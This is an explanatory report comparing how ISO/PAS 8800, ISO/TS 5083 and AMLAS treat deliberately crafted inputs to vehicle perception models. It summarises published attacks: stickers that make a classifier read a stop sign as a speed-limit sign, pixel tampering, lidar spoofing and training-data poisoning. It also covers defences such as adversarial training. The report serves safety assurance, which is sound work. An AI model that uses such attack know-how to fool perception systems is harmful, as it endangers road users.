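# Adversarial robustness in machine-learning assurance frameworks for road vehicles: ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083 and AMLAS

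## What are the three frameworks, and what counts as a deliberately crafted input?

Cars with driver assistance or automated driving depend on perception models, which are machine-learned components that use sensor data to locate and classify objects. For example, a perception model may detect a pedestrian, the edge of a lane or a stop sign in a camera image. Engineers train the model on labelled examples instead of writing rules for telling one sign from another. The rules it learns are encoded in millions of numbers, which nobody can check line by line like ordinary software.

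An argument that the car is safe therefore has to rest on other evidence. Engineers usually set it out as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. To write one for a machine-learned component, they can use two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and a University of York method called AMLAS.

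A wide range of attacks can defeat the machine learning in automated vehicles and endanger people inside and outside them, according to *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Hamon and colleagues, 2021), a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It is hard to see at a glance what engineers should do about these attacks under the three documents, partly because ISO sorts road-vehicle hazards by cause, and an input designed to fool a model fits more than one cause.

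### The three documents

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, was published in December 2024. PAS stands for publicly available specification, a format ISO uses to get a document into use sooner than a full International Standard would allow. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related systems that include electrical or electronic systems using AI and are installed in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. The scope in ISO's public catalogue covers the risk of unsafe vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". This list names types of failure in the AI element but not their causes, such as attacks or fog, so it does not show whether attacks are covered.

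In the introduction, which is in the free preview, ISO writes that AI has too many uses in cars, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on processes or products. The document instead concentrates on principles for building a project-specific assurance argument, meaning the claims, reasoning and evidence about one system. It probably contains no list of mandatory tests with pass marks, for attacks or for anything else.

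ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, was published in April 2025. TS stands for technical specification, the format ISO uses for subjects still under technical development. The document covers the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that carry out the whole driving task at automation levels 3 to 5, from level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, to level 5, where the system drives anywhere without one. ISO wrote it for suppliers, system integrators, vehicle manufacturers, transport operators and regulators, and it runs from design through verification and validation to operation on the road. It replaces ISO/TR 4804, a technical report from 2020. The foreword, also part of the free preview, lists "connections to cybersecurity concerns" among the main changes.

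*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* comes from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York rather than from a standards body. The Centre dates the launch of AMLAS to 2022. Engineers work through its six stages alongside the development of a machine-learned component. At each stage they fill in argument patterns, which are reusable templates of claims and evidence with blanks for the particular system. At the end they have an explicit safety case for that component. AMLAS was not written specifically for cars, and the worked examples on the Centre's page are a satellite system that detects wildfires, a tool that advises on sepsis treatment, and an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians.

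ISO/TS 5083 is one of the documents that apply to the whole vehicle, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers its AI elements. Suppose a company is building an automated shuttle that must stop for pedestrians. The vehicle-level team has to identify a missed pedestrian as a hazard, assess its severity, and determine what the perception model must achieve to keep the risk acceptable. ISO places this analysis outside ISO/PAS 8800, which applies once a safety requirement has been assigned to the AI element. If the vehicle-level team never considers an attacker, it will not give the AI team any requirement about one, however carefully the AI team builds its assurance argument.

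Annex B of ISO/TS 5083, which ISO describes as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems, links the two documents. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023), a slide deck on the standards then in preparation, gave the annex's title as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI", but the published contents list calls it "Safety for artificial intelligence (AI)". The earlier title shows that the drafters at one point had both subjects in view, though a working title is weak evidence about content and the change may have been only editorial.

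AMLAS is not part of this arrangement. ISO does not list it among the publications related to ISO/PAS 8800, and the Centre for Assuring Autonomy says that new standards refer to AMLAS but does not name them on its page. In practice, AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 overlap because both lead to an argument about a machine-learned component, and a company can use the AMLAS patterns to build the argument that ISO asks for.

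### Who has to follow them

None of the three frameworks is binding by itself. ISO standards are voluntary, and the forewords of both ISO documents refer to an explanation of this. But a carmaker may require conformity in a supplier contract, or an authority may ask for it, and the exact wording then matters. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Notes, examples and "informative" annexes explain or illustrate, and a company can claim conformity without following them.

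The contents lists in the free previews show eight annexes in ISO/PAS 8800 and eight in ISO/TS 5083, all labelled informative. Any material on attacks in Annex B of ISO/TS 5083, the part on AI, is therefore guidance rather than a requirement. So is the annex of ISO/PAS 8800 that details the safety-related properties of AI systems, where one might look for a discussion of robustness. York offers AMLAS itself as guidance for anyone to download and use.

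Outsiders also have trouble checking what the ISO clauses require. ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for the 172-page ISO/PAS 8800 and offers only the foreword, contents list and introduction for free. Much of what circulates about the document is secondary material, such as conference slides, consultants' summaries and papers by people who took part in the drafting. A claim that the document "requires robustness" can rest on a clause with "shall", a heading in the contents list or somebody's slide, and these differ greatly in strength as evidence.

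This wording may also change soon. ISO moved ISO/PAS 8800 to the stage "to be revised" on 10 February 2026. On 7 October 2026 it registered projects for two full International Standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. The scope of each refers to unsafe behaviour "due to AI errors", again without specifying where the errors come from. Part 2 is meant to set requirements for any AI technology, and later parts are meant to refine them for particular methods such as machine learning. Both projects are at the very start of drafting, and the 2024 text remains in force for now.

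### What counts as a crafted input

A crafted input is an input, or an object placed in the scene, that someone designed to make a model give a wrong output. Machine-learning researchers call it an adversarial example. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to stay correct when an attacker chooses the worst input from a specified set, so a claim of robustness means little without that set.

In the best-known physical case, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. To a person it still looked like a stop sign with stickers on it, but the road-sign classifier under attack classified it as a speed-limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers had used the classifier itself to compute the stickers' size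 and position. Their threat model, the statement of what an attacker knows, can change and wants, assumed that the attacker knew the classifier's inner workings, could change only the face of the sign, and wanted one particular wrong answer. Dede and colleagues later produced a similar error by adding a sticker-like pattern to an image, which made a traffic-sign model mistake "keep right" for "priority road". They also noted in 2021 that work on such attacks consisted of theory and experiments in controlled settings.

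Crafted inputs can also be digital. An attacker who can reach the data on its way from the camera to the model can alter the pixels directly, with changes too faint for a person to notice. Dede and colleagues also did this, and their sign detector reported more than a hundred signs in a scene that contained two. The physical version matters more here because the person with the stickers needs no access to the vehicle and does no hacking in the everyday sense.

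A crafted input differs from distribution shift in its designer's purpose. Distribution shift is a difference, not chosen by an attacker, between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Snow on a stop sign is distribution shift if the training images contained little snow. So is a sticker for a local band, since whoever put it there was not thinking about the classifier. An attacker's sticker may look equally odd to a passer-by, but the attacker searched for a pattern that fools the classifier.

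Sensor spoofing and data poisoning are easy to confuse with attacks that use crafted inputs. In sensor spoofing, the attacker feeds the sensor a false signal, such as laser pulses that make a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) register an obstacle on an empty road. The model may then interpret its data correctly even though the data are false. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing before it is installed in a car. Both are serious and need their own defences, such as checks on the sensor signal or control over who can alter a dataset. What the three frameworks require about crafted inputs is a separate question.

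### Where the standards put an attack

ISO addresses different causes of harm in different standards, and both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 build on that division. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed memory chip or a software bug that sends the wrong braking command. It assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as intended.

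That assumption often fails for perception. An emergency braking system may mistake a road sign for a car in front and stop the vehicle on a motorway, even though every part is working. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases. Its central concept is the functional insufficiency, a shortfall in specification or performance that can cause a hazard although nothing has broken. A triggering condition, here the circumstances that led the system to misread the sign, exposes the shortfall. ISO lists lack of robustness to variations in sensor input as an example cause and adds that such factors are relevant to machine learning.

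ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), is the standard that covers attacks. ISO wrote it jointly with the engineering association SAE International and describes it as complementary to ISO 26262. It defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions to realise a threat scenario, and its counterpart to the safety case is the cybersecurity case. The same ISO subcommittee contributed to ISO 21448, ISO/SAE 21434, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083, so rivalry between committees cannot explain any gap between them.

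ISO 21448 sets out the division in a table in its introduction, which is in the free preview. A shortened version follows.

| Cause of the hazardous event | Standards to which ISO assigns it |
|---|---|
| Faults in electrical and electronic systems | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiencies, including those of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 |
| Poor design of the interface between car and driver | ISO 21448; a European statement of principles |
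| The sensor technology itself, such as eye damage from a lidar beam | Specific standards, such as IEC 60825 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or other road participants | ISO 21448; ISO 26262 |
| Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Active infrastructure, communication between vehicles, external systems | ISO 21448; ISO 20077; ISO 26262; IEC 61508 |
| Vehicle surroundings, such as other road users, passive infrastructure and weather | ISO 21448; ISO 26262; standards on electrical interference |

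The table appears to assign attacks to ISO/SAE 21434. The scope clause of ISO 21448 supports this reading, since it excludes "cybersecurity threats" and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Attacks do not count as misuse either. A note to the definition of misuse excludes use of the system with the intention to cause harm, and someone who puts stickers on a sign is not using the system.

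The stickered stop sign still fits badly in the row on attacks, which refers to vehicle security vulnerabilities. That phrase is a stretch for a classifier that runs exactly as its developers built it. Two other rows fit easily, because a traffic sign is passive infrastructure in the vehicle's surroundings and a model that misreads one has a functional insufficiency in an AI-based algorithm. ISO's definitions of functional insufficiency and triggering condition do not mention anyone's intentions. Under those definitions, ISO 21448 covers the weakness in the model whether or not anyone attacks it, and excludes only the deliberate use of that weakness.

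The overlap between ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 is a problem because the two standards define risk differently. In ISO 21448, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Weather and vandals are very unlikely to produce by accident the exact pattern that defeats a classifier, so a team using this definition can reasonably accept the weakness. In ISO/SAE 21434, risk combines the impact of an attack with its feasibility, and stickers are cheap, which makes the attack easier to carry out. The same weakness can therefore be acceptable under one standard and unacceptable under the other, so much depends on which team handles it. The cybersecurity team will see it only if its threat analysis and risk assessment, the ISO/SAE 21434 procedure for identifying and rating attacks, treats a roadside sign as a way of attacking the car.

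ISO/PAS 8800 adopts much of this division, because ISO presents it as a tailoring or extension of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI elements. The free preview lists five related publications, none of them on cybersecurity. This is consistent with leaving attacks to other documents, but also with covering them in its own clauses under the heading of robustness, and the introduction alone is not enough to tell which.

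### Three possible answers

A framework might require a robustness argument that covers attacks. This requirement would appear as a "shall" in an ISO clause, or a claim in an AMLAS pattern, that engineers can satisfy only by stating what an attacker may do and showing how well the model performs under attack.

A framework might instead leave attacks to cybersecurity processes, either by excluding them from its scope or by referring the engineer to ISO/SAE 21434. How well this works depends on whether those processes cover attacks that never touch the car's electronics.

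The remaining possibility is that the framework covers crafted inputs only as a form of distribution shift. It would then require robustness to varied inputs, and a team could meet that requirement by testing against rain, glare and dirty lenses without considering deliberate attempts to fool the model. This can look much like a requirement for adversarial robustness because both use the word "robustness". The treatment of crafted inputs may differ between documents, and also between the requirements and the informative annexes of a single ISO document.

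## Does ISO/PAS 8800 require an argument about deliberately crafted inputs?

ISO/PAS 8800 probably does not explicitly require an argument about deliberately crafted inputs. The fullest public account of its requirements is *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide that the British Standards Institution (BSI) published a month after ISO/PAS 8800 came out. Hawkins works at the University of York and sits on the British committee that mirrors the responsible ISO subcommittee. He lists 29 "shall" requirements, and none of them mentions attackers, adversarial examples or cybersecurity.

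His guide is a secondary account, and he warns that it omits some requirements. The list covers the derivation of safety requirements, design, data and testing, but has no separate entry for the assurance argument or for operation. Several of the 29 entries are so broad that a team would struggle to claim conformity if it knew that stickers fool its model and ignored this. ISO/PAS 8800 seems to require a team to deal with a weakness it has found, but it is much less clear that the team has to look for weaknesses that only an attacker would exploit.

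### What the free text leaves open

The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 published in ISO's catalogue doesn't mention crafted inputs, but it is broad enough to include them. Classifying a stop sign as a speed-limit sign is an output insufficiency on any ordinary reading of the term. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and the catalogue text for ISO/PAS 8800 has no such exclusion. The drafters may have thought it unnecessary, since ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 21448 and a reader could assume the exclusion carries over.

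ISO/PAS 8800 is unlikely to contain a blanket requirement about attacks because it covers any safety-related use of AI in a car, including an engine control unit with no camera. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to a model that estimates a battery's state of charge, a system without complex sensors, for which a rule to test against stickers would make no sense. ISO also states in the scope that the document does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, the family of models that Eykholt and colleagues attacked.

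The absence of a cybersecurity standard from ISO's table of related publications is weaker evidence than it looks, because the table's title limits it to "other publications on AI safety". The table does include ISO 26262, though, which isn't really an AI publication. Clause 2 would be better evidence because it lists the normative references, the documents a user needs to apply ISO/PAS 8800, but the free preview stops just before it. An engineer with a paid copy can check whether ISO/SAE 21434 is there.

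The headings support the same conclusion as Hawkins's list. No heading in the published contents list, or in the more detailed contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft, contains the words "adversarial", "attack" or "security". The closest is subclause 14.6.3, on "misuse prevention in the field", but attacks are not misuse in the sense of ISO 21448. The full text may well mention attacks in a note or table row, which would not need a heading, but the headings make it unlikely that attacks have their own subclause.

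### How a robustness requirement reaches the AI team

The ISO/PAS 8800 process starts with vehicle-level analyses done outside the document, which *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes as a precondition for the AI safety lifecycle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes a vehicle-level risk target already broken down into error rates and probabilities for the AI component, and that no such breakdown exists for level 3 systems.

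Requirements expressed as error rates also do little to account for an attacker. In Hawkins's example, a camera-based model detects traffic signs, and the vehicle-level analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The engineers convert this into a requirement that the model shall correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the frames that show one within 80 metres. Two more requirements cover false detections and limit position errors to 1.2 metres.

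If the 95% is an average over all frames, a model could meet it while never detecting one stop sign in twenty, as long as it detected the other nineteen in every frame. Hawkins partly guards against this, because the car sees each sign many times as it approaches and the decision software can wait for several detections before acting. That works for errors that come and go between frames, but stickers stay on the sign. In the drive-by test by Eykholt and colleagues, they fooled a different classifier in most frames. One such sign on a long route would barely change the average, so the model would still pass.

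The causal model in subclause 6.7 is the first part of the document that could cover attacks. In the introduction, ISO describes the model as a way to understand the sources of functional insufficiencies and to derive safety requirements and risk-reduction measures from them. According to the contents list, the model consists of a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause, and a classification of errors by their effect on safety.

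Hawkins distinguishes AI errors caused by functional insufficiencies of the machine-learned component from those caused by random hardware failures or systematic faults in the platform that runs it. In the stop-sign case, the AI error is the wrong classification, and it is caused by an insufficiency that the stickers expose, regardless of who put them there.

So the causal model can include the weakness even if it leaves out the attacker. But engineers can only classify causes they have thought of, and a test drive is likely to make them think of rain and glare, not of a pattern that somebody would have to compute.

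Clause 9 covers the derivation of the AI safety requirements. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO recommends deriving them from six inputs:

- functional requirements
- safety requirements that the vehicle level has allocated to the AI system
- the definition of the input space
- AI safety properties
- safety analyses of the AI system
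- functional insufficiencies that appear in operation

An attack could arrive through any of these except perhaps the first. The list is a recommendation according to that paper, and Hawkins's "shall" requirements on the same step are mostly about traceability. Each refined requirement must trace to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario, or a root cause of an insufficiency or its triggering condition. "An attacker alters a stop sign" would be a legitimate critical scenario, so a team could write a conforming requirement based on it, but leaving it out would break no traceability rule.

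Hawkins also reports that the team must justify its refined requirements as reasonable for achieving the allocated safety requirements or for preventing or mitigating the insufficiencies. An assessor could raise attacks here by asking why the justification does not address a published method of preventing a model from detecting stop signs.

### Is a stickered sign inside the input space?

The team must also define the input space, which Hawkins divides into two parts. The syntactic input space covers data formats, such as image size and resolution. The semantic input space covers the world outside the car, and in his example it follows the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work.

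Any photograph of a stickered sign is inside the syntactic space because it has the right size and resolution, and so is an image whose pixels were altered on the way from the camera. Whether these images are also inside the semantic space is a matter of judgement, because an ODD usually describes roads, weather and traffic, and a team can do that without saying whether anyone has tampered with the signs.

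Hawkins's own example comes close to including them. He sets a performance requirement that the mean average precision shall be at least 0.90. This is a score between 0 and 1 that combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed ones. His robustness requirement is that the same score shall hold across a simplified list of conditions:

| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
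| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

A sign with an attacker's stickers on it has minor damage and perhaps 10% obscuration, so the robustness requirement, read literally, covers it. A team could still meet the requirement by testing only images with scratches, dirt and overhanging branches. The score is an average over images that the team collects or generates, and the team does not have to look for the worst pattern that still counts as "minor".

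The data requirements are similar. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026), which refers to the standard clause by clause, places completeness and representativeness among the dataset properties in clause 11. In Hawkins's example, complete data means samples for every viable combination of the features in the table above, and relevant data means images like those the car's own camera will produce. A dataset can have both properties without containing any crafted images, because the people who prepare it are trying to match ordinary driving.

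### Testing, safety analysis and operation

The broadest requirement in Hawkins's list is that engineers verify the AI system to provide evidence that it conforms to its safety requirements and, separately, evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". Reading a stop sign as a speed-limit sign because of a few strips of tape is surely an unintended property, so on a strict reading this clause could support a demand for adversarial testing without any change to the text. But no one can test for the absence of every unintended property, and a team will look for those that its test methods tend to find.

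Those methods come from conventional software. Hawkins writes that test cases shall follow best practice, with an appropriate combination of four techniques from ISO 26262-6, the software part of the functional-safety standard. The four techniques differ in how well they deal with crafted inputs.

Analysing the requirements produces no adversarial test cases if no requirement concerns attacks. Equivalence classes are groups of inputs that the program should treat alike, so that a few tests can stand for the whole group. An engineer would put the stickered sign in the same group as a clean one, but the model treats them differently, so a test of one cannot stand for the other. Boundary values, such as the heaviest fog in the range, are the wrong place to look because a crafted pattern works in clear daylight. The fourth technique, error guessing, is the most natural way for an attack to enter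 the test plan, since a tester who has read about the stop-sign attack would guess it at once, but it depends entirely on the tester's knowledge or experience.

Test cases must verify the safety requirements only within the specified input space, so a team that has left tampered signs out of the semantic space does not have to test them. Hawkins's worked example shows that a team can get much stronger evidence than a sample of test images provides. He uses DeepCert, which finds how far a condition can worsen before the model fails its requirements and gives both test results and formal verification. The chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. A method of this kind could search a set of changes available to an attacker, but the example applies it to weather.

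Clause 13 covers safety analysis, and ISO describes its approach in the introduction as "focused on insufficiencies". The techniques there seem broad enough to include a malicious person's actions. Annex E, for instance, works through an example of STPA, a method in which analysts model how a system is controlled, identify unsafe control actions and then look for scenarios that could cause them. A car failing to brake because somebody altered a sign would be a valid scenario in such an analysis, but whether it appears depends on the analysts.

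Once the car is on the road, clause 14 calls for continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, field data collection, an evaluation of field risk and, where necessary, retraining. Insufficiencies found in operation feed back into the derivation of requirements, so the team would have to treat one revealed by an attack in the field like any other. The weak point is detecting the attack, because a model that misreads a stickered sign usually does so with high confidence and without an error message. The manufacturer will learn of the misreading only if another sensor disagreed or somebody reported an accident.

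The strongest requirement is in an earlier clause, under which the team must identify and report to the vehicle-level developers any case in which the AI system does not fully conform to its safety requirements, or meets them in only a limited part of the input space. Hawkins lists the known insufficiencies and the matching parts of the input space among the work products, the documents a team has to produce. A company whose own security researchers had shown that stickers defeat its sign detector would find it hard to omit that result, unless it had already defined tampered signs as out of scope. It could also avoid having to report such a failure by never testing for it.

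### The assurance argument and Annex B

Clause 8 covers the assurance argument, including its context, the categories of evidence and the evaluation of the finished argument. A team would record an assumption such as "nobody has tampered with the traffic signs" in the context. This would at least let a reader see that the argument does not cover attacks and ask who does.

Annex B gives an example argument structure, which takes up 14 pages in the published version. In the August 2024 draft, most of the annex was a pattern for supervised machine learning, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples. The rest dealt with "assurance claim points", places in the argument where engineers give their reasons for trusting a particular step. The draft had one example each for an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence.

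The first type matters here because someone would have to defend the assumption that nobody tampers with signs, which is not credible for every city. The draft headings do not show the pattern's assumptions. ISO also changed the annex's title between the draft and publication, from an argument for "an AI-based vehicle function" to one for "an AI system", so the details may have changed too.

### Robustness in Annexes D and G

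Annex D, titled "Detailed considerations on safety-related properties of AI systems", is two pages long. ISO presents these properties as support for a convincing claim that no unreasonable risk remains, and describes them as a subset of the general AI properties in the terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989. Robustness is very likely one of them, since Hawkins builds his example on performance and robustness, and ISO refers readers to ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on assessing the robustness of neural networks, for further guidance on the properties.

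That reference is worth following, even though ISO says only that such documents "can be used". iTeh Standards, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) - Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, lists test engineers and safety teams in the automotive industry among the intended users of the report, which covers statistical, formal and empirical methods. Statistical methods measure performance on samples. A formal method can prove that a network's answer stays the same for every input in a given set, which is the guarantee a team would want against an attacker. The reference alone does not favour formal methods, because a team can cite the report whichever method it picks.

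Annex G, on architectural and development measures, has 15 pages. In the draft, three of them cover data distributions, with separate headings for out-of-distribution data (inputs unlike anything in the training set) and distributional shift, each with "its mitigation". Later headings include "Robust learning", which is about a page long, and "Augmentation of data". Distributional shift therefore has its own heading, while attacks get at most part of a page.

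"Robust learning" is the most likely place to find adversarial training, in which engineers craft inputs during training and teach the model the right answers for them. The term usually includes adversarial training, as does a subclause with nearly the same title in the technical report discussed next. If "Robust learning" does cover it here, the technique is optional, because the annex is informative.

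*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a paper on large language models in cars, lists the methods that ISO/PAS 8800 suggests for value alignment, which means making a system pursue what its users and designers want. One of these methods is "robustness testing", which the paper describes as a quantitative evaluation of a model on a well-defined task. It does not say that the test has to include an attacker. Readers who search the full text of ISO/PAS 8800 for "robustness" will find it in several contexts, and should check what the model is supposed to be robust against in each.

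### What ISO/IEC TR 5469 says about attacks

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the general framework of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an older technical report on functional safety and AI for all industries, which explicitly addresses attacks. Its text is public because the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical adoption of it. As a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 sets no requirements.

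Subclause 8.5, "Resilience to adversarial and intentional malicious inputs", divides crafted inputs into two classes. The first class breaks the software, for example by overflowing a memory buffer, and existing IT security standards cover it. The second makes the model compute a wrong answer while the software runs normally. The report warns that best practice and existing standards for non-AI systems are not sufficient for this second class. It describes attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see, and stickers on physical objects that make a model's output diverge sharply. Because an input crafted for one model often works on others, the report rates practical attacks as "very likely" and a significant threat.

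It proposes that engineers first evaluate how an attack would affect functional safety, taking into account the camera and any processing ahead of the model, and then decide how much protection is appropriate. They also analyse who the attackers and victims could be, and in some cases may leave out protection if the only possible victims are the possible attackers. That exemption would hardly ever apply on a public road, where a stop sign altered with stickers endangers anyone crossing.

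The countermeasures include a form of adversarial training that the report calls adversarial robust training. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to reduce the average error on the training examples. The adversarial version first defines a set S of changes that an attacker could make to an input. For each image x with the correct label y, it looks for the change δ in S that causes the largest error, L(θ, x + δ, y), and then adjusts θ to reduce the average of these largest errors. The result depends on S, so training against faint pixel changes does not necessarily help against stickers.

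According to the report, two other defences, MagNet and Defense-GAN, which try to clean up the input before it reaches the model, have both failed in some scenarios, and combining several models does not always help. The report's subclause on testing lists generating adversarial examples as one way to search for data that upset a model's stability.

Three notes restrict all this. According to the first, the report is about achieving functional safety even when an AI-specific security threat is present, not about controlling the malicious action itself. This is a sensible division of work, and it means the safety team cannot hand the problem over entirely to the security team. The other two notes overstate the conflict when they describe the properties that protect against malicious inputs and attacks as "contradictory" to those that ensure functional safety. Training against attacks can reduce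 a model's accuracy on ordinary images, which is a real conflict when ordinary errors are also dangerous, but a model that anyone can fool with stickers is not obviously safer.

### Whether ISO carried this over

According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 considers and adapts four subjects from ISO/IEC TR 5469: safety properties, virtual and physical testing, confidence in the use of AI development frameworks, and architectural redundancy patterns. The TR 5469 subclause on malicious inputs is in the chapter on properties and risk factors, so it could have been adapted along with the safety properties. Comparing the two documents' headings gives a rough idea of what was adapted.

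| Subject in ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Closest heading in ISO/PAS 8800 | Where the heading appears |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual and physical testing (9.4) | Virtual testing vs physical testing (12.5.5) | Published contents list |
| Environmental changes, including drift (8.4.2) | Distributional shift and its mitigation (G.3.3) | August 2024 draft |
| Redundancy and diversity (10.2.4) | Measures for architectural redundancy (G.1.2) | August 2024 draft |
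| Robust learning, including adversarial training (10.3.2) | Robust learning (G.4.2) | August 2024 draft |
| Compression and knowledge distillation (10.3.3) | Knowledge distillation or the teacher-student model (G.7.3) | August 2024 draft |
| Attention mechanisms and saliency maps (10.3.4) | Attention or saliency maps (G.4.7) | August 2024 draft |
| Adversarial and malicious inputs (8.5) | None | |

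The training techniques in ISO/IEC TR 5469 seem to reappear almost as a block in an annex of ISO/PAS 8800. However, no heading in ISO/PAS 8800 corresponds to the subclause that explains why attacks need special attention. A paragraph of Annex D or an example may include that explanation, but readers are less likely to find it there than in ISO/IEC TR 5469, where "adversarial" appears in the contents list.

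Some practitioners already treat adversarial inputs as a security matter outside ISO/PAS 8800. In *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"*, Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025) discuss stickers on road signs under security risks, and name adversarial examples as the possible attack on traffic-sign recognition. They discuss ISO/PAS 8800 later, under safety standards, without mentioning attacks. Two of the three are senior specialists at the vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, one in cybersecurity and the other in functional safety, so the article is a fair sign of how the industry reads the document, though not evidence of what its clauses contain.

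### The successor documents

ISO and IEC are turning ISO/IEC TR 5469 into a technical specification with requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* (2024), on requirements, entered the work programme on 6 May 2024 as ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, the same day as *Part 3* (2024), which gives examples of application. In August 2025, Wooderson and colleagues described the specification as still under preparation and expected it to also include concepts from ISO/PAS 8800. If the drafters turn the material on malicious inputs into requirements, carmakers will be able to assess themselves against a cross-industry text, though not one specific to vehicles.

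On 16 March 2026, ISO abandoned an attempt to revise ISO/PAS 8800. The abandoned proposal, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), was for a second publicly available specification, on general requirements, with the same scope as the 2024 document. Two International Standard projects, which ISO registered on 7 October, replace it.

Their scope no longer includes the sentence about using safety-related properties to support an assurance claim, perhaps because it will move into the text of one of the parts.

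The structure matters more, because Part 2 is the general part and has to suit the battery estimator as well as the sign detector. A specific requirement about crafted images would be as awkward there as in the 2024 document. It would fit better in the later parts on particular methods, such as machine learning.

Another opportunity to address deliberately crafted inputs is a technical report that DIN (2026) lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. The ISO working group on safety and AI began it on 2 June 2026. A technical report cannot set requirements, but teams copy worked examples, and Hawkins's example includes fog and glare but no attacker.

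## Does ISO/TS 5083 treat attacks on perception as a safety matter or a cybersecurity matter?

ISO/TS 5083 classes attacks on perception as a cybersecurity matter, though the safety team still has part of the work. The clearest evidence is in ISO's free sample of the text, where a note to the definition of cybersecurity adds that it "can include considerations of malicious modifications to the driving environment". An attacker who puts stickers on a stop sign makes such a modification. The public text of ISO/PAS 8800 has no passage that applies as directly to this case.

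The note permits that reading but does not impose any requirement. ISO's free previews omit the clauses that determine whether a company must test its sign detector against stickers. The public evidence on those clauses consists of headings, a draft and secondary accounts.

### What a level 3 or level 4 system has to show

ISO/TS 5083 covers only driving automation features at levels 3 and 4, so it excludes a car that could drive anywhere without a person. It also exempts any system that was in operation or under development before its publication, such as a robotaxi service that was already carrying passengers in early 2025.

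For everyone else, the main product is a safety case for the ADS. In the published text, ISO ties each safety case to one feature, such as a highway pilot, in one environment. The published sample ends before the definition of safety, but a draft that ISO circulated in November 2024 defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk. Under that draft, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts".

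ISO took both definitions from ISO 26262, and neither refers to a cause. A pedestrian hit by a car suffers the same harm whether the car misread a tampered sign or its brakes failed. Under these definitions, a safety case that leaves out attackers is incomplete unless it relies on another document to cover them.

According to the contents list, a team building the safety case defines the feature, decides how much risk is acceptable and derives safety requirements (clause 6). The team then designs the system and verifies it against those requirements (clause 7), validates the vehicle's operation (clause 8) and monitors it on the road (clause 9). ISO describes the safety case as layered, so presumably a claim about the whole vehicle rests on claims about its parts, and the sign detector's assurance argument under ISO/PAS 8800 would be one of the lower layers.

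According to a note in the draft, the validation environment can differ from the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). A team could therefore validate the vehicle against signs an attacker has tampered with, even if the ODD doesn't mention them.

The other is clause 7's treatment of everything outside the ADS. One subclause covers external prerequisites and assumptions, and another covers how the team verifies or confirms them. The assumption that nobody has tampered with the traffic signs would fit here, and a team that wrote it down would have to find someone to confirm it. However, the examples in the contents list are training users, instructing first responders, and organising robotaxi and freight services, so ISO seems to have had people and organisations in mind more than road signs.

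### The places where cybersecurity appears

The note on the driving environment is evidently a deliberate addition, made to cover tampering with the road. ISO adapted the definition of cybersecurity from ISO/SAE 21434. ISO/TS 5083 replaced *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020), also known as ISO/TR 4804, which has an earlier version of the definition without the note.

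The note also covers more than crafted inputs. Stealing a stop sign or painting a false lane line is a malicious modification too, and either would mislead a human driver. A team could consider only those cases and never ask whether a pattern that people ignore would fool its model.

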